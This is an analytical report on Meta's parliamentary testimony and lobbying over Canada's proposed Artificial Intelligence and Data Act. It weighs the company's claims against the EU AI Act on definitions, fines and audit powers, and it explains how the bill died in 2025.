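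Near the end of the hearing, Garon listed the laws that the witnesses had suggested changing, including the Canada Health Act, the Patent Act and the three that Curran had named. He said that amending them all would take endless work, especially in a Parliament like the current one, and would end with no regulation at all. He asked whether proposing these changes was "a rather clever way" of saying that the companies did not want any regulation.

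Foster answered that they did support good regulation and that existing regulators could act sooner than a new one. Garon then asked each company for a written list of the laws it wanted changed, and Foster called this "a significant undertaking".

His suspicion seems unfair to Curran, who had told the committee that passing something was a good idea. But he was right about the practical difficulty. She had said "a quick amendment" to the Canada Elections Act could address election disinformation, but by the time Canadians voted in April 2025, Parliament had amended neither that act nor the Criminal Code to deal with deepfakes.

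### Meta and the 2025 election

Curran appeared before Parliament again on 24 October 2024, during the House of Commons ethics committee's study of disinformation. Her colleague Lindsay Hundley, who worked on foreign influence campaigns, gave Meta's evidence on AI. Hundley said that such campaigns were using generative AI to produce more material, including fake newsreaders in operations from China, but that this had not stopped Meta from detecting and removing them. She gave no figures for AI-generated content, but cited researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute who had found that AI audio and doctored videos from one Chinese operation attracted little or no engagement from real users.

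Curran spoke mostly about fact-checking. She said that Meta worked with more than 90 organisations worldwide, a network she twice described as the largest of any online platform. She said that it used Agence France-Presse in Canada and was considering a second Canadian partner for the coming election. When fact-checkers found a post false, Meta could cover it with a warning, show it to fewer people or, in serious cases, remove it.

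At the same hearing, X's representative defended a different approach, in which users write notes correcting misleading posts. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would adopt a similar system in the United States and end its fact-checking programme there. The change did not initially apply to Canada, but by the time the Canadian campaign began, Meta was already withdrawing support from the fact-checking network that Curran had presented as a strength.

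The Media Ecosystem Observatory, an independent research group based at McGill University and the University of Toronto, reported that some Facebook ads during that campaign imitated news outlets and used deepfakes of politicians to promote investment scams. Meta's disclosure rule for political ads could do little about these because it relied on advertisers to be honest about using AI. Watermarks from AI generators would have depended less on advertisers' honesty, but a scammer could still have chosen an open model and removed the watermark.

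## Matching other countries' rules, and industry pressure until the bill died

Meta's specific objections rested on a general one, that Canada should not adopt AI rules no other country had. Curran told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that governments were still working out common standards. The G7 was doing so through its Hiroshima process, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, was also working on AI governance. The United States, the United Kingdom and others had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, and the White House had collected voluntary commitments from leading AI companies.

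Curran therefore wanted the details left to regulations, which could follow the outcome of these discussions. If the amendments set Canada's rules first, companies might face unique requirements in what she called "a relatively small market", and the Canadian AI industry would suffer. She concluded that Canada should "at the very least not exceed" the EU.

The point about Canadian industry has some merit. AIDA would have applied to AI made available in international as well as interprovincial trade, which seems to include exports. If so, a Toronto company selling only to Americans would have had duties that its American competitors did not. Curran's warning that overregulation would drive research out of the country is weaker. The duties would have begun when a company put a system on the market, so Meta could not have escaped them by moving its Montreal laboratory.

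Perkins asked how Canada could match other countries' legislation when they had no such laws. Curran called this "a really good question" and said the lack of laws was a reason to prefer the original bill. But the processes she had listed were producing voluntary codes, not laws. The G7 had already published its code of conduct in October 2023. It recommends that developers of the most advanced systems test them, including through outside testers, report their limits, and work on watermarks. Section 7 would have made much of this compulsory for every general-purpose system.

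The minister claimed that his amendments brought AIDA closer to other countries' rules. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada wrote in its guide that no consensus on the key concepts existed when the government tabled the bill, but that definitions had since converged. The department moved its definition of an AI system towards the OECD's new one. It also followed the EU on when duties begin, on substantially modified systems, and on internal accountability.

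The department's definition was closer to international practice than Meta's. The OECD had revised its wording in November 2023, and the EU adopted a very similar definition. Meta cited the OECD as its starting point, but the phrase "human-defined objectives" in its proposal comes from the older OECD version. Meta's definition also required a system to keep improving itself, which neither OECD version does.

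The amendments also probably settled less than Curran suggested. Sookman (2023), in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0*, made nearly the opposite complaint, that regulations would still determine all the key obligations, with no principles from Parliament to guide them. Both complaints are partly right, since the amended act fixed the kinds of duty but left much of their content open. Sookman also noted that cabinet could have changed the list of high-impact systems without considering whether Canada's trading partners regulated the same systems. Requiring cabinet to consider this would have addressed some of Curran's concern, but Meta did not propose it.

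Later events partly support her caution. Most of the EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because technical standards were not ready. In the United States, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the standards work that Meta had wanted Canada to wait for. A country that had copied either approach might have had to revise its rules. But there may never be a settled international position to wait for. Masse had a similar worry about Canada's digital services tax, which Curran said Meta would happily pay if it were "globally harmonized". He told the committee that an OECD deal could take another decade.

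### Whether AIDA went beyond the EU's law

Curran told the committee that "in a number of respects" AIDA went well beyond the EU's AI Act, the most stringent proposal in the world. Amanda Craig of Microsoft had already cited a comparison by the law firm Osler, which she said contained 11 examples of Canada going further.

The claim holds as worded. Besides content ranking, the clearest example is the outside assessment that AIDA would have required for every general-purpose system. The EU has no such rule and requires safety testing only for models that pose systemic risk. It also exempts some systems in high-risk fields if they perform only a narrow procedural task, whereas AIDA would at most have lightened their duties.

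In other respects the EU's law is stricter. It bans some uses, including social scoring and building facial recognition databases from scraped online images. It also applies to public authorities, which AIDA left out, and its high-risk list includes education, migration and critical infrastructure. A committee witness quoted on openparliament.ca considered the European thresholds stronger. Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that AIDA was out of step with the EU because it did not address risks to human rights. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *10 Key Takeaways* also describes AIDA's scope as narrower.

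Matching Europe could have meant adding to AIDA as well as cutting it. *Planned Obsolescence*, a report by CIPPIC, a public interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, recommended making the original bill more prescriptive, following the European model. *The Canadian AIDA and the EU AI Act*, a journal article, found the two laws "increasingly aligned" after the minister's amendments and the final European text. Curran treated the EU's rules only as an upper limit for Canada's, and Meta's amendments would have made Canada's rules for general-purpose AI much weaker than the EU's.

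She also told the committee that the EU's act did not have the support of countries like France, which wanted to give its own industry a chance to flourish. This was out of date, because the ambassadors of all 27 member states, including France, had approved the text five days earlier, on 2 February 2024. France, Germany and Italy had previously resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, and President Macron had criticised the deal that negotiators reached in December 2023.

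### Fines

Brad Vis asked the witnesses whether they knew of any other AI legislation with fines as high as 5% of global revenue. None did, and Curran said, "Similarly, we're not aware." Two months earlier, EU negotiators had agreed on fines of up to 7% of global revenue for prohibited uses of AI, and up to 3% for most other breaches. The EU's Digital Services Act, which already applied to Facebook and Instagram, allows fines of up to 6%.

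The 5% figure applied to AIDA's most serious offences, such as knowingly using illegally obtained personal information to build a system, or releasing a system knowing it was likely to cause serious harm, if that harm then occurred. For breaches of ordinary duties, such as neglecting a risk assessment, the maximum was 3% of global revenue or $10 million, whichever was greater. The EU used the same percentage.

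AIDA did stand out for its use of criminal law. As Mondaq's *Primer on AI Regulation in Canada* explains, it combined administrative penalties and prosecutions for regulatory offences with separate "true criminal offences", for which a convicted individual could have gone to prison. The EU's act provides for administrative fines and creates no crimes of its own, though member states can add other penalties. Craig and Foster objected to AIDA's criminal provisions. In its brief, Meta did not ask for any change to the penalties.

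### Audits and remote access

In her boldest international claim, Curran said the AI and Data Commissioner's power to conduct audits and access user data remotely was "unprecedented in liberal democracies, and even non-liberal countries".

Under the amended section 15, the commissioner could act only with reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules or was likely to. The commissioner could order the company to audit itself or hire an independent auditor, or could conduct the audit directly. A direct audit could involve entering any place except a home, using the computers there, copying data, removing items and testing AI systems. Remote access counted as entering, but the owner or person in charge had to know about it, and it could last no longer than the audit needed. If the minister requested an audit without reasonable grounds, the commissioner had to refuse in writing.

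The EU and the UK had comparable powers by then:

- The EU's AI Act gives authorities access to the data used to train and test high-risk systems, by remote means where appropriate. The European Commission had proposed this in 2021.
- Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can inspect a large platform's premises and demand access to its databases and algorithms.
- The UK's Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, lets the regulator Ofcom require a platform to show it remotely, in real time, how its algorithms work.

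Section 15 was arguably broader than any one of these, because it allowed an official to enter a company's systems remotely and copy any data there. Canada already had a similar power in the Cannabis Act of 2018, which treats remote access by inspectors as entry, with nearly the same limits.

Curran had a better case on privacy, although she exaggerated when she said the commissioner could access data "without any concern for privacy". Section 15 did not require a warrant, and the owner's knowledge is not the same as consent. Section 15.2 expressly allowed the commissioner to demand personal information. The amendments required the commissioner to protect confidential business information, but for personal information they only restricted sharing with other agencies. The federal Privacy Act would have applied to the department, but someone whose private messages ended up in an audit might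 reasonably have wanted more protection.

Meta asked the committee to delete all of section 15, including audits by independent firms. Parliament could instead have required a warrant for remote access or kept private messages out of reach. Even the 2022 bill, which Curran had called "pretty good", let the minister order audits. Without section 15, the commissioner could have read a company's accountability framework and its view of which rules applied to it, but would have had no express power to demand its test results and little means of checking a claim that it had tested its safeguards.

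Curran was more accommodating about who should hold these powers. When Vis suggested that the commissioner report to Parliament instead of the industry minister, she called it "a great idea". Some of Meta's critics agreed. The *Joint letter of concern* to the minister argued that a department with a mandate to support the industry should not regulate it. Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*, a law firm's post-mortem on the bill, also recommends an independent officer of Parliament.

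### The warning about product launches

Iqwinder Gaheer, a Liberal member, asked how the companies would manage to comply with AIDA. Curran said that Craig, who had answered first, was "being very diplomatic", and that compliance costs would be incredibly high. "Would that mean certain products may not be launched in Canada? Maybe," she said. IT Business compared the moment to a mask dropping, which seems a little unfair because Curran added at once that all four companies had the money to meet very high standards. Her main warning was about smaller Canadian firms.

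Still, members had reason to take the "maybe" seriously, because Meta had blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since August 2023 rather than pay publishers under the Online News Act (formerly Bill C-18). Masse asked whether the company was studying how the block affected young people's exposure to misinformation. Curran replied that youth safety was a separate issue and did not say whether any such study existed. She called the removal of news "a compliance strategy" and said Meta would restore news if the government exempted the company from the law.

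Meta avoided the payments by blocking news, and the rest of Facebook kept running. It could not have avoided AIDA's rules on ranking without withdrawing the feed itself, which would have meant more or less leaving Canada. Holding back a new AI product is much easier. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The warning was credible for new AI products, but much less so for Facebook or Instagram.

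### Lobbying by Meta and others

All four companies lobbied on the bill after the government tabled it. Curran confirmed in May 2023 that Meta was in the federal lobbying registry, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #79 for Canadian Heritage*. It is hard to tell how much of Meta's lobbying concerned AIDA, because companies have to record only a general subject for each contact, as Reevely (2022) explained in *The Room Where It Happens*. Meta's subsidiary Facebook Canada recorded six contacts between the start of May and late July 2022, the period in which the government tabled Bill C-27, and Google recorded 54. Bills on streaming and online news were before Parliament at the same time, so those totals are weak evidence of lobbying on AIDA. Lobbied Canada's *Facebook Canada*, an unofficial copy of registry data, describes the company's interests as "ranging from consumer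 privacy to artificial intelligence".

In 2024 Facebook ranked fifth for lobbying among seven large technology and media companies, according to The Tech Lobby's *2024 Tech Lobby Annual Report* (2025). The lobbying covered many subjects, including Bill C-27. The seven companies' lobbying of members of Parliament rose 46% from 2023 and shifted towards Conservatives. That may have had less to do with AIDA than with polls pointing to a Conservative government.

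The Logic's *Tech giants to Ottawa* described the four companies as "lining up against" AIDA. The description fits Amazon better than Meta, since Amazon's Foster doubted a general AI law was workable, while Curran thought passing something was a good idea. Microsoft wanted a narrower definition of high-impact AI and no criminal penalties, and Google wanted clearer tests for harm.

After the hearing, on 1 March, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent the committee further comments on the amendments on behalf of members in finance, retail and manufacturing as well as technology. The same day, ITIF, an American technology think tank, called the government's reasons for regulating AI flawed in its *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee* (2024) and asked for a narrower bill with exceptions for low-risk systems. Sookman (2024) argued in a paper for the Macdonald-Laurier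 Institute that Canada should wait and follow the United States and the United Kingdom.

Some civil society groups went further than Meta and wanted AIDA removed from Bill C-27. The joint letter to the minister argued that removing it would also give the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology time to deal with the bill's privacy problems. Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group told the committee that the bill's national security exemptions were unacceptable. These groups wanted stronger protection than the government offered, but their opposition also made it harder for ministers to suggest that only companies disliked AIDA.

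### How the bill died

The Liberals had a minority government, so the opposition parties could outvote them on the committee. Tech Newsday reported that the opposition used this majority in autumn 2023 to demand details of the minister's amendments. In spring 2024, members began going through the bill clause by clause, starting with the privacy law in Part 1. They became stuck on the proposed privacy tribunal, which would have heard appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions and imposed fines. The government wanted to keep the tribunal, but opposition members saw it as an unnecessary extra layer.

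AIDA came last in the bill, and the committee never reached a vote on it. From the autumn, a dispute over government documents took up most of the House's time. On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and killed the bill.

Industry pressure does not directly explain much of this. Meta's main objections did not concern the tribunal, and no committee majority voted for or against its amendments. The companies may have mattered indirectly, by giving Conservative members such as Perkins arguments for taking the bill slowly. The government also helped delay its own bill by waiting seventeen months to produce the full amendments. If it had tabled AIDA separately, the tribunal could not have held AIDA up.

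### Federal policy since

After the April 2025 election, the new prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence. Solomon soon signalled that he would put more weight on AI adoption and its economic benefits than on regulation. The government published a national AI strategy in June 2026. Sookman (2026), one of the witnesses, reports in *AI Regulation in Canada* that the industry committee was again hearing evidence that month on the "Opportunities, Risks, and Regulation of AI".

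The government has also returned to privacy with Bill C-36, which Solomon sponsors, according to the Parliament of Canada. The bill would enact a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, and its title mentions no equivalent of AIDA. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association has lobbied for the bill to include "robust restrictions" on the use of AI tools, according to Lobbied Canada's page on the contacts of Normand Wong, a Justice Department lawyer.

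Meta's recorded lobbying in 2026 is easier to connect with online safety than with privacy or general AI rules. *Lobbying heats up in anticipation of Internet safety bill* (Penrose, 2026) named Meta among the companies lobbying Ottawa in the weeks before Bill C-34. Lobbied Canada lists further activity by Facebook Canada on 26 May and 16 July, but the descriptions are too general to show whether Bill C-36 came up.
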